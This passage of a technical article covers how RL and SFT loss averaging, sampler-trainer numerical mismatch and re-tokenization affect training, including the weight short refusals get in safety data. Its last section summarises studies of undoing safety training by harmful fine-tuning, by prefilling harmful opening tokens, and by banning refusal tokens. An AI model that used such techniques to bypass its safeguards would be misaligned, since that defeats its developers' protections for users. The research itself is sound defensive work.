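| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 68.0 | 80.0 | 6,757 | 11,014 |

The scores come from four mathematics benchmarks for the first model and two for the second. The gain was smaller on six benchmarks with images, where LUSPO scored 45.6, GSPO 43.6 and GRPO 44.0. LUSPO did worse than both on DynaMath, one of the six.

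Removing the division made responses longer here and shorter in the Dr. GRPO experiment. Both results are possible because the division favors short correct answers and long incorrect ones, so its net effect depends on which kind dominates the updates. A length curve is therefore a poor way to tell which denominator a program uses. The reward can also affect length more than the denominator does. *Gazal-R1* (Adly, Samy and Fawzy, 2025) added a penalty for overlong responses when training a medical model, and the average length fell from 1,428 tokens to 245 before recovering to 465.

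TRL users can make nearly the same correction as LUSPO by changing an existing setting from the sequence mean to the token mean. Hugging Face's recipe for GSPO uses the sequence mean. Every token in a response has the same ratio and advantage, so this mean is s × A. The token mean instead adds up n copies of that value for a response of n tokens, which multiplies the response's term by its length. The result differs from LUSPO only in the denominator shared by all responses.

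### Token means over part of a batch

If a program takes DAPO's token mean separately in each micro-batch and then averages the results, it computes a mean of means instead of a mean over all tokens. The Swift library offers both variants. In its *Loss Types*, the option "bnpo" divides by the number of tokens in the local batch, and "dapo" divides by the number on all processes. Gradient accumulation does not appear in the "dapo" formula, so users should check that the count also covers all micro-batches in the update.

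Adly and colleagues used DAPO's formula for Gazal-R1 to avoid the length bias, but normalized over only the local batch. They note that the results vary slightly with the local batch size, even if the total batch size stays the same. Long responses often take so much memory that only one fits in a micro-batch. The variation is then no longer slight, because the token mean of a single response is its sum divided by its own length, which gives GRPO's loss instead of DAPO's.

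The four responses from the earlier example show how much depends on the grouping. The weights are again in ten-thousandths:

| Micro-batches | Right, 100 | Right, 300 | Wrong, 600 | Wrong, 1,000 | Same as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Token mean |
| 100 with 1,000; 300 with 600 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.5 | None of the four methods |
| 100 with 300; 600 with 1,000 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 | Balanced Aggregation |
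| Each one alone | 25 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 2.5 | Sequence mean |

The case in the third row can arise unintentionally if the program sorts responses by length to reduce padding and the wrong answers happen to be the long ones. Sorting then changes the balance between rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones.

Dividing by the token count of the whole update gives the weights in the first row, however the responses are grouped. With the constant normalizer, the program doesn't need a token count, but it does need the number of responses in the whole update, just as DPO needs the number of pairs. If the program fills micro-batches to a token budget, one micro-batch may hold two long responses and another twenty short ones. Averaging within each micro-batch would then give each short response a tenth of the weight of a long one.

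## When the sampler and the trainer disagree about probabilities

Small errors in a model's probabilities do little harm in pretraining, because the training text is the same whatever the model computes. In reinforcement learning, the sampler generates the text from its own probabilities, and the trainer then computes gradients as if the text had been sampled from the trainer's probabilities. The two programs load the same weights but rarely produce exactly the same probabilities, so the update can be wrong even if the masks and denominators are correct.

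### The importance ratio

The gradient derived earlier is an average over responses drawn from the model being trained. Let p(y) be the trainer's probability for a response y, q(y) the sampler's, and A(y) the advantage. Then

Σ p(y) A(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × A(y) ∇log p(y)

The right side is an average over the sampler's responses, so the program can estimate it by weighting each response by the importance ratio p(y)/q(y).

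Without this weight, the update favors tokens that the sampler picks more often than the trainer would. Suppose the trainer gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, but the sampler picks the first one 60% of the time. Both lead to equally good answers with an advantage of +1, so the update should leave their probabilities unchanged. But 60 of every 100 samples raise the first token's probability and only 40 raise the second's, so the first becomes more likely. Weighting the samples by 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 corrects this, because 60 × 0.83 and 40 × 1.25 both come to about 50.

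Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call this error the drift. Subtracting the group's mean reward makes advantages average zero over the whole group, but not over the responses that share a beginning, so the drift remains. It pulls the trainer toward the sampler when the expected advantage is positive, as it is halfway through a sound solution, and pushes the trainer away when the expected advantage is negative, as it is after a mistake.

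The ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios. If 1,000 token ratios are each 0.1% above 1, the product is 2.7. Most programs therefore weight each token by its own ratio. This corrects for the mismatch in that token's probability, but not for the mismatch in the probability of the text before it.

PPO and GRPO also use a ratio for the clipping described earlier. With r as the ratio and ε usually 0.2, the loss for a token is

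−min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

A token with a positive advantage has no gradient once r exceeds 1.2, and one with a negative advantage has none once r falls below 0.8. If r compares the trainer's current probability with the one the sampler reported, it has two parts:

p_new / q_old = (p_new / p_old) × (p_old / q_old)

p_old is the trainer's probability before the update. The first factor measures change in the model, and the second measures only the mismatch between the trainer and the sampler. If a token's probability is still 0.36 in the trainer but the sampler reported 0.28, r is 1.29. If the advantage is positive, the program drops the token from the gradient even though its probability in the trainer has not changed.

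Some programs avoid this by having the trainer recompute the old probabilities, so r starts at exactly 1. The mismatch no longer triggers clipping, but the sampler still generated the text, and the drift remains.

### Where the two programs differ

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format most common in training, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. If the program adds the two ones first, the result is 258. Samplers and trainers use different kernels (the routines that run on the GPU), which add numbers in different orders. Even one kernel may change its order when the batch size changes. Pretraining does not expose these differences because one program computes both the loss and its gradient.

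The number format can also make the sampler and trainer disagree. Bfloat16 keeps seven binary digits after the leading one, compared with ten in float16, the other 16-bit format, and 23 in 32-bit arithmetic. If the trainer stores its weights in 32 bits and sends rounded bfloat16 copies to the sampler, small updates may not reach the sampler for a long time. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight of 1.0 needs about 3,900 updates in the same direction before its bfloat16 copy changes. Pretraining doesn't use the rounded copy to generate training data.

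In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different expert, and so through different weights. If two experts score 0.3001 and 0.3000 and only one can be chosen, rounding can reverse their order.

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), a paper from the Qwen team, notes that the gap between the final probabilities widens when the sampler and trainer choose different experts. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that in a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the differences were small and consistent with rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were also small, but a few were very large, especially where the two programs chose different experts in many layers. Pretraining avoids this mismatch because it chooses the experts once per token and computes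 the gradient through the same ones.

Temperature controls how random sampling is. The sampler divides the model's raw scores by it before turning them into probabilities, and the trainer has to do the same. Pretraining code has no such step because pretraining doesn't involve sampling. Suppose two tokens have scores that differ by 1. At a temperature of 0.7, the sampler picks them with probabilities of 0.81 and 0.19, but a trainer that leaves out the division computes 0.73 and 0.27. For the less likely token, the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's is then 1.39, well past the clipping limit. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reports an informal test without the division, in which the model moved away from its starting point faster than expected and performed worse.

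Even if the trainer applies the temperature, the sampler may report probabilities from before the sampler applied it. The V1 engine of vLLM, a widely used sampler, does this, according to an answer on the vLLM forum in *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text*. Another answer, in *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, says that the "processed" values in that version include the temperature, penalties and any restriction to the most likely tokens. Upgrading the sampler can therefore change the ratio even if the training code stays the same.

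Dropout zeroes a different random set of activations on each forward pass. In pretraining, the backward pass uses the same random choices as the forward pass, so dropout only adds noise. In reinforcement learning, the ratio compares probabilities from two separate passes with different activations dropped, so it can differ from 1 before the weights have changed. *Tülu 3* warns that dropout could push every ratio past the clipping limit and leave no gradient. Dropout can also distort DPO's log-ratios.

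Hausknecht and Wagener (2022), in *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, measured the damage from dropout on simulated robots. On a running task, PPO with 10% dropout reached 61% of the performance it had without dropout. When they saved the sampler's dropout masks and reused them in training, it reached 95%. With 25% dropout, the figures were 21% and 82%. The benefit was less consistent on Atari games. In a small GPT network, 10% dropout disturbed the outputs about as much as 75% dropout did in a simple network. Language model developers usually turn dropout off instead.

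### Clipping tokens that have not changed

Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes a failure on a very easy task. The reward was minus the length of the response, so Qwen3-0.6B only had to learn to stop immediately. With a 32-bit trainer and a bfloat16 sampler, it failed to learn this in 100 steps. The developers then tried other combinations:

| Trainer's calculations | Sampler | Learning rate | Did it learn? |
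|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | bfloat16 | 10⁻⁶ | No |
| 32-bit | 32-bit | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| bfloat16, weights stored in 32 bits | bfloat16 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| float16 | float16 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| 32-bit | bfloat16 | 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| bfloat16, weights stored in bfloat16 | bfloat16 | 10⁻⁶ | No |
| bfloat16, weights stored in bfloat16 | bfloat16 | 10⁻⁵ | Yes |

Training failed when only the trainer used more precise arithmetic, because its arithmetic no longer matched the sampler's. Training failed for a different reason in the second-to-last row, where most updates were too small to change weights stored in bfloat16.

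To measure the mismatch's effect, the developers ran an extra bfloat16 pass in the trainer at every step and split the logarithm of the ratio into real change in the model and a precision gap. The gap averaged 0.076 in absolute value, exceeded 3 for the worst tokens, and was about 50 times as large for rare tokens as for common ones. At step 3, when the model had barely changed, the program clipped 13.5% of tokens when the formats were mismatched and 1.0% when they matched. At step 5, the gap alone accounted for clipping 17.2% of tokens, and real change accounted for 0.4%.

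The developers first suspected that the gap prevented learning by giving tokens the wrong weights. They tested this by raising ε to 10, which in practice turns clipping off but leaves the gap in the ratio. The model learned about as well as with matched formats. It also learned when they kept the 32-bit gradient but set the ratio to 1 or calculated it from the extra bfloat16 pass. So the clipping prevented learning, rather than the wrong weights or the 32-bit gradient.

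According to Hugging Face, the same gap is harmless in pretraining and SFT because their loss is an average of −log p. A rounding error slightly raises or lowers each term, and the errors in the gradient roughly average out. The loss has no ratio and no clipping limit that could remove a token entirely. The data are also fixed, so one poor update does not make the next batch worse. In reinforcement learning, however, a model that fails to improve keeps producing the same poor responses, and the program keeps clipping the same kinds of tokens.

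### Training without any mismatch

Even when the sampler and trainer use the same number format, they run different kernels, so their probabilities can still differ. Hugging Face considers this remaining difference negligible, and it was for its 100-step task. Longer runs in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) suggest that it is not always negligible.

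VeXact is a sampler that uses the trainer's own model code and kernels that always add in the same order, so its probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. In a comparison, vLLM's probabilities were usually very close to the trainer's. On one mathematics problem, however, Qwen3-8B continued "The problem states" with "that" in vLLM, while the trainer's most likely next token was a colon followed by line breaks. The average gap per token was small, but the largest gaps in log-probability were near 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

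The first comparison used REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient with one update per batch and no clipping. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics problems with 64 GPUs. With vLLM, performance began to fall after step 280. The training reward dropped from 0.574 to 0.255 and the AIME 2024 score from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward kept rising to 0.753 and the AIME score to 0.534. A dense model with 1.7 billion parameters was also more stable with VeXact. Clipping explains Hugging Face's stalled runs, but these results show that a mismatch can ruin training even when clipping isn't used.

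The researchers then trained the smaller model with GRPO, making four updates per batch:

| Sampler and old probabilities | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact | Stayed around 0.93 |
| vLLM, recomputed by the trainer | Fell from 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, then fell to nearly zero after step 1,665 |
| vLLM, as reported by the sampler | Fell to about 0.4 |

Runs with other random seeds, another dataset and a Llama model led to the same conclusion. With recomputed probabilities, the usual measures of how far the model had moved stayed close to normal for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling.

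Using the sampler's own probabilities gives the correct denominator, but the gradient still improves the model as the trainer computes it, which may not improve the model as the sampler computes it. One experiment on GSM8K tested this by measuring how the log-probabilities of earlier tokens changed after updates. In the first ten steps, 17.3% of the changes went against the sign of the advantage with vLLM, and none did with VeXact. The reward curves are stronger evidence than these percentages. The VeXact result is surprising, since tokens share weights and even an exact update can raise one token's probability at another's expense.

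### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What it removes | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Identical kernels with a fixed order of addition | All numerical mismatch | Slower kernels, and each model needs matching code in both programs |
| The same 16-bit format | Most of the difference in rounding | Kernels can still differ |
| Ratio from an extra low-precision pass | The precision gap in the ratio | One more forward pass per update |
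| Replayed routing | Different choices of experts | The program must store and move the choices; no use for dense models |
| Capped ratios | Much of the drift | Some bias remains |
| Rejected responses | The worst mismatches | Lost training data |

Hugging Face recommends float16 in both the sampler and the trainer if the hardware and software support it. Its three extra bits of precision make rounding eight times finer than in bfloat16, but its range is much smaller, so large numbers can overflow. The default recommendation is bfloat16 calculations with weights stored in 32 bits. Turning off clipping takes no extra compute, but it removes the protection against overly large changes to the model.

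Replayed routing records which experts the sampler chose and makes the trainer use them too. In the version introduced by *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), the trainer still calculates how much weight each chosen expert gets, so the router continues to learn. The records can be large. If the sampler chooses 8 experts per token in each of 48 layers, a response of 10,000 tokens needs 3.84 million entries.

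*Relax* (2026), a report on a training system, found that replay reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38% and, after some engineering, added almost no time. But the reward curve was the same with and without replay, so the experiment showed no benefit for learning. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) tried two variants of replay and found no satisfactory gain in stability. *PR2* (2026) points out that replay can also prevent gradients from reaching experts that the updated router would now choose. *Router Drift Control* (2026) leaves the trainer's routing alone and discards responses whose routing has changed too much. Combined with capped ratios, this improved both stability and validation scores.

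Multiplying each token's gradient by its exact ratio p_old/q_old would remove the bias in the choice of that token, but a few very large ratios can dominate an update. In Yu and colleagues' measurements on a trained mixture-of-experts model, the upper bound on the gradient estimate's error was more than 20 times as high with exact ratios as with no correction. Programs therefore usually cap the ratio, often at 2.

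A fixed cap mostly affects tokens that the model considers unlikely. Yu and colleagues show that

p_old / q_old = p_old + (1 − p_old) × d

where d is the trainer's odds for the token divided by the sampler's.

If d is 3, the ratio is 2.8 for a token with a probability of 0.1 but only 1.02 for one with a probability of 0.99. A cap of 2 on the ratio lowers the first ratio but leaves the second unchanged, although the programs disagree equally about both tokens. Yu and colleagues cap d instead, which gives the ratio a tighter cap for more likely tokens. Their method had the highest average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three mixture-of-experts models they tested.

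In the VeXact experiments, rewards stayed close to those of the run without mismatch when a cap on token ratios was combined with the rejection of whole responses whose total mismatch was too large. But identifying which settings worked required comparing them against that run.

The best correction also depends on the source of the mismatch. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on Countdown, the number puzzle described earlier. One sampler used 8-bit arithmetic with up-to-date weights, another kept its initial weights throughout, and a third did both. Besides capped ratios, they tested score centering, which subtracts the average push that the sampler's choices would give at each position and so removes the drift. Accuracy was 8.2% before training and 46.5% after training with a matching sampler:

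| Sampler | No correction | Capped ratio | Score centering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 26.4% | 43.2% | 46.5% | 46.0% |
| Initial weights | 0.2% | 20.9% | 12.2% | 32.0% |
| 8-bit and initial weights | 0.2% | 27.1% | 18.4% | 30.5% |

Rounding errors stay about the same size during training, so centering alone was enough for the 8-bit sampler. Outdated weights cause a gap that grows with every update, and no correction in the table fully made up for it. The test set had only 64 problems, so small differences between the columns mean little.

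### Text that comes back as different tokens

All of these remedies assume that the sampler and the trainer process the same tokens. This assumption can fail when a model uses tools over several turns. The code that runs the conversation decodes the model's tokens into text to find the tool call, adds the tool's result to a list of messages, and tokenizes the whole conversation again for the next turn or for training. Decoding tokens and tokenizing the text again does not always return the original tokens.

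For example, a model may generate "HAVING" as the tokens "H" and "AVING", while the tokenizer splits the same word into "HAV" and "ING". Both versions have two tokens, so the arrays still match in length and the program keeps running. But the trainer calculates a gradient for "HAV", which the model never sampled, and may divide its probability by the one the sampler reported for "H". If these are 0.2 and 0.001, the ratio is 200. In other cases the number of tokens changes, as when "T" and "he" become the single token "The", and the program may stop with an error about array sizes. Pretraining doesn't have this problem because the tokenizer processes each document once, and the model trains on the resulting tokens.

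The trainer must therefore receive exactly the tokens that the model sampled. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) states the rule as "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". The program keeps one growing list of token IDs. It decodes the model's tokens only to find tool calls, tokenizes only the tool's result, and appends the new tokens to the list. It can build the loss mask at the same time because the origin of each piece is known. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a system that works this way and stores the sampler's log-probabilities with the tokens. The server in *Miles v0.1* (2026) also stores the chosen experts, since replayed routing only works if the tokens match.

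To append a tool result, the program needs the markers that the chat template puts around it. It can get them by rendering a dummy conversation with and without the result and taking the difference. This works only if adding the result leaves the earlier text unchanged, which was true of 18 of the 19 model families that Hugging Face checked. The exception was Qwen3, whose template puts an empty reasoning block before a tool call and removes it once a result follows. Changing one line of the template fixes this.

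The practical effect of re-tokenization is less clear. *AT²PO* (2026) attributes unstable training of a search agent mainly to this problem, and reports that keeping the original tokens removed the mismatch. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) measured the effect of re-tokenization on single updates by splitting tokens without changing the text. On three-digit addition, splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as using a different batch of eight responses did.

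Real re-tokenization changed far fewer tokens. When Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded responses from four models, at most 5.2% of the responses and 0.08% of the tokens changed. They also trained on a fixed set of GSM8K responses, using either the original tokens or a version with a tenth of them split. The original tokens gave better final accuracy in 14 of 18 pairs of runs, but the average advantage was 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8.

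These were single-turn responses, and agents face larger changes. Rebuilding a tool call from its parsed form can alter its spacing or the order of its fields. In Dong and Qin's constructed examples, rebuilding changed the text of all nine tool calls, and reapplying the chat template changed the text of four of six conversations. Reweighting the tokens is unlikely to repair such errors. Dong and Qin prove for a simplified model that, even when the text is unchanged, in general no weighting makes the updates from two tokenizations agree unless both are zero.

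Some agents deliberately change their history, such as by deleting old reasoning or replacing many turns with a summary. Later turns then follow text that the model never produced in that form. One solution is to train on each turn as a separate example, with the exact prompt the model saw. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) notes that this keeps the tokens correct but wastes computation, because the trainer processes the shared beginning again for every turn. Hugging Face instead suggests treating everything up to the last edit as a prompt and training only on what follows. If the agent edits its history often, this may leave only a few hundred tokens to train on out of the tens of thousands the model generated.

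## What happens to short refusals and other safety data

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by mixing safety examples into its training data. Many refusals are a sentence or two long, while ordinary answers can have a thousand tokens. How the training code averages the loss therefore matters more for refusals than for almost any other training data.

### A refusal's share of the loss

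Suppose 10% of the examples are refusals of 30 loss tokens and 90% are answers of 1,000. The weighting formulas for SFT give the refusals these shares of the loss weight:

```
sequence mean   0.1 × 1    / (0.1 × 1    + 0.9 × 1)      = 10%
square root     0.1 × 5.48 / (0.1 × 5.48 + 0.9 × 31.62)  = 1.9%
token mean      0.1 × 30   / (0.1 × 30   + 0.9 × 1,000)  = 0.33%
```

Under the mean of means, the share depends on which examples land in the same micro-batch. If r of the m examples in a micro-batch are refusals, they get 30r / (30r + 1,000(m − r)) of its weight. With one example per micro-batch, the expected share is 10%. With two random examples, 18% of micro-batches contain one refusal and 1% contain two, so the share is

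0.18 × 30/1,030 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.5%

Two thirds of this share comes from the 1% of micro-batches that contain only refusals. The share drops to about 0.5% with four examples per micro-batch and to 0.38% with eight, which is close to its value under the token mean.

These percentages are calculated rather than measured. If a team has the averaging bug and trains with one example per micro-batch, fixing the bug cuts the refusals' share from 10% to 0.33% with no change to the dataset. Moving to a GPU that fits four examples per micro-batch cuts the share nearly as much, even with the bug still in place. A team that chose its amount of safety data while the bug was present may well get a less cautious model after fixing it. To restore the 10% share under the token mean, refusals would have to make up 79% of the examples, or each one would need 33 times its normal weight.

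*Fixing It in Post* (2025), which compares post-training datasets, says its software sums the token losses so that shorter examples don't have a disproportionate influence on the gradient. In a safety mixture, the shorter examples are often refusals.

Some refusals are long. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 325-token refusal by Llama-2-7B-Chat. If all the refusals in the example were that long, their share under the token mean would be 3.5%.

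### Weight and gradient size

An example's share of the gradient can differ from its share of the loss weight, because the gradient also depends on how badly the model predicts each token. A token the model already predicts with near certainty contributes almost nothing.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradients of different responses to the same four harmful prompts, using Llama-3-8B. A fixed refusal had a loss of 6.74 and a gradient norm of 58.6, while safe responses written for each prompt had a loss of 1.23 and a gradient norm of 7.3. At the start of training, a fixed refusal can therefore have about eight times as much influence on an update as its weight suggests. The measurement covers only the model's output layer, and the responses differed in length as well as wording.

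The strong effect of the extra weight probably doesn't last. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that a model learned to reproduce a fixed refusal almost perfectly within about 100 steps, including on harmful prompts it had not trained on. It learned an unrelated fixed sentence just as fast. Once the model predicts the refusal well, extra weight has little effect. The weight should matter most for refusals the model has not yet learned, and for requests where other examples train it not to refuse.

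Gradient size is also a poor guide to how an example affects safety. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored ordinary training examples by how far each one pushes a model toward unsafe behavior. Raw gradients tended to give higher scores to examples with short responses, even when those examples did no more damage, so the final method rescales every update to the same magnitude. Song and colleagues point out that under AdamW, a common version of Adam, the ratio of two loss weights is not the ratio of the resulting parameter changes.

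### What the Tülu 3 ablation shows

No published experiment seems to have changed only the divisor and measured both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The best evidence comes from experiments that changed the data, or changed the loss in other ways.

For *Tülu 3*, Lambert and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without its safety datasets, which supplied about 111,000 of the 939,000 SFT prompts (12%). Removing these datasets lowered the average on six safety tests from 93.1 to 74.7 but barely changed most other scores. The recipe sums the token losses, so a model can score high on safety even when all tokens are weighted equally.

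But the ablation is weak evidence about the effect of weighting. Removing the data reduces its weight to zero and also removes every example of how to handle such prompts. A smaller positive weight might have had almost no effect, or most of the effect of removal. The safety datasets also include harmless prompts that the model should answer, so the 12% isn't all refusals. When the team compared summed and averaged losses, it published only the average score over all benchmarks, which could hide a change in safety.

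Another run from the same set left out 100,000 general chats, and the safety score rose to 95.2. Leaving them out raised the safety datasets' share of the prompts from 12% to 13%, but it also removed whatever the chats teach the model about answering requests, so the cause of the higher score is unclear.

### The first few tokens

The shares above count every token of a refusal equally, but whether a model refuses depends mostly on its first few words. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The pretrained version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When they made it start with "I apologize, but I cannot", that fell to 2.1%, because the model had already learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal.

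The reverse also works. When the researchers started the chat model's response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan et al., 2024) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 800 prompts from six kinds of attack. Of the model's 480 refusals, 478 began within the first five tokens, which suggests that a model that doesn't refuse at once rarely does so later.

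Harmful fine-tuning changes the same few positions. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and found the largest losses and gradients on the first tokens. Six updates raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning lowered the probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models.

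This changes how worrying the 0.33% is. Under the token mean, the first token of a refusal counts exactly as much as the first token of an answer. If we count only the weight on first tokens, the same mixture looks like this:

| Averaging | Refusals' share of all weight | Refusals' share of the weight on first tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence mean, or mean of means with 1 example per micro-batch | 10% | 79% |
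| Square root | 1.9% | 39% |
| Mean of means, 2 examples | 1.5% | 34% |
| Mean of means, 4 examples | 0.5% | 14% |
| Token mean | 0.33% | 10% |

So at the point where the model chooses between refusing and answering, the token mean weights refusals by their share of the dataset rather than drowning them out. The averaging bug had inflated that weight to as much as 79%, so fixing it still reduces the push toward refusing. The other 999 tokens of each answer change the same network, so the right-hand column also shows only part of the effect.

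### Extra weight on safety tokens

If a few tokens carry the decision, developers can weight or protect those tokens directly. Qi and colleagues did this for later fine-tuning on other data. Their loss compares each token's probability with its probability in the original safe model. Once the token has become more likely than it was, its weight shrinks. The constraint is tight for the first five tokens and loose afterward. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave harmful answers 1.5% of the time before fine-tuning:

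| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, ordinary SFT | Harmful answers, constrained | Task score, ordinary SFT | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The method prevented most of the damage but noticeably reduced performance in mathematics. It protects refusals by limiting how much the new data can change the first tokens of a response, which is different from giving refusals more weight in the original safety training.

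The second approach is to add refusal targets. Yuan and colleagues trained models to produce the word "sorry" at every position of a harmful answer, without training them on the harmful text. A 300-token harmful answer therefore adds 300 loss tokens that teach refusal, ten times as many as a 30-token refusal. With 3,000 safety examples among 60,000 ordinary ones, the average success rate of six attacks on Llama-3-70B fell from 70.6% to 8.8%, and the helpfulness score barely changed (81.9 to 81.4). The method changes both how much weight refusals get and where in the answer the model learns them, so this result doesn't show that more weight alone would help.

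Qi and colleagues tried a simpler version with 256 safety examples, in which a refusal follows up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. After this training, attacks that started the chat model's response with five harmful tokens succeeded 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. Their loss formula gives safety examples a weight of 0.2 and ordinary examples a weight of 0.8. As written, it sums the token losses in each response, so the safety data gets 20% of the total loss weight only if both kinds of response have the same average length.

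*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared the token probabilities of a safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B with those of its pretrained version and selected the 50 tokens that safety training had raised the most, such as "I", "cannot" and "but". Making these tokens more likely during generation reduced the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same to 50 random tokens gave a rate of 35.0%. Banning the selected tokens raised the rate to 41.5%. The test used only harmful prompts, so a model that refused everything would also have scored well. When the researchers held the probabilities of the selected tokens near their original values during fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 5.8% to 9.3% of the time on one test and 13.5% to 29.5% on another, with about the same task accuracy as ordinary fine-tuning.

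Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, also limited training to 50 tokens. They made a teacher by adding a "refusal direction" to a model's internal activations, then trained the original model to match the teacher on those tokens only, using 100 harmful prompts. Averaged over seven safety tests, the rate of harmful answers changed as follows:

| Model | Before | After | General ability, before and after |
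|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% | 0.9% | 71.7; 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% | 1.5% | 68.9; 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% | 4.1% | 63.6; 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 3.5% | 63.6; 63.2 |

The gains are clear for the Qwen models and small for the Llama models. The teacher also refuses harmless requests, so a test for over-refusal is especially important. The stable general scores rule out widespread refusal of ordinary questions, but the models may still refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

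Token weighting can also go wrong. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) weights each token of a refusal by how much more likely it is under a safety-trained model than under the reference model. With the simplest setting, a token with a probability of 0.8 under the first model and 0.1 under the second counts eight times as much as one to which both give the same probability. The paper's method, W-DOOR, also trains the model to unlearn harmful answers. When Li and colleagues ran W-DOOR as a baseline for SafeSteer, Llama-3-8B's score on school mathematics fell from 66.3% to 1.4%, while its rate of harmful answers hardly changed (3.8% to 3.7%). The unlearning may be to blame rather than the weights, and Li and colleagues, who were testing a competing method, may not have found the best settings for W-DOOR. Still, the result is a reason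 not to judge such methods by safety scores alone.

A program can also move weight toward the decisive tokens without giving refusals more weight overall. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that treating all tokens equally weakens the training signal on the tokens that express the refusal. They train a model on its own safer behavior in English, and give a token more weight if the English-assisted version is confident in it and the unassisted version is not. They then rescale the weights to average 1 within each response and divide by its length, so every response has the same total weight, as it does under the sequence mean.

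### A requirement for each example

All of these methods still require someone to choose how much refusals should count. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) instead keeps the model close to a helpful reference model while requiring the probability of refusing to be above one threshold for every harmful training prompt and below another for every harmless one. Each prompt has its own multiplier, which grows while the model violates that prompt's requirement and shrinks once the model meets it. Refusals that are hard to learn therefore end up with a large weight and easy ones with almost none, whatever their length.

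They compared the individual requirements with a requirement on the average over all prompts, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 12,000 safety examples. Both versions could reach a 100% refusal rate on harmful test prompts. The individual requirements lowered the model's AlpacaEval win rate by 5%, and the average requirement lowered it by 9%. Among the worst 5% of cases, the mean violation was 0.09 with the individual requirements and 0.31 with the average requirement.

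A single larger weight for all refusals may not have the same effect. In another experiment, on ranking search results, Hounie and colleagues raised a fixed penalty, which reduced moderate violations but left the largest ones almost unchanged. If refusals behave similarly, multiplying their weight by 33 would mostly reinforce the ones the model already gets right. Individual requirements make the training program more complicated, however, and so far the evidence for them comes from small models.

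### Refusing harmless requests

Giving refusals more weight can make a model refuse requests it should answer, so it is not always safer. Suppose the training data contain borderline requests, such as questions about household poisons, and half of the examples refuse in 30 tokens while the other half answer in 1,000. If the model can't tell the two halves apart, training with the token mean makes it refuse half of the time. The sequence mean favors the shorter response, as explained earlier, so the model refuses 97% of the time. With square-root weighting, it refuses 85% of the time. The averaging bug with one example per micro-batch has the same effect as the sequence mean, so fixing it could reduce over-refusal as well as caution. These effects are also derived, and nobody has tested them directly.

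A developer may be able to give safety data more weight with less of this side effect by using the token mean and multiplying the weight of every example in the safety set, including harmless requests that sound dangerous but that the model should answer. The extra weight then applies equally to refusals and answers, so the balance between them on borderline requests stays as it is in the data. The set needs enough of these harmless requests, however. Lambert and colleagues found that including them helped keep Tülu 3 from refusing too much.

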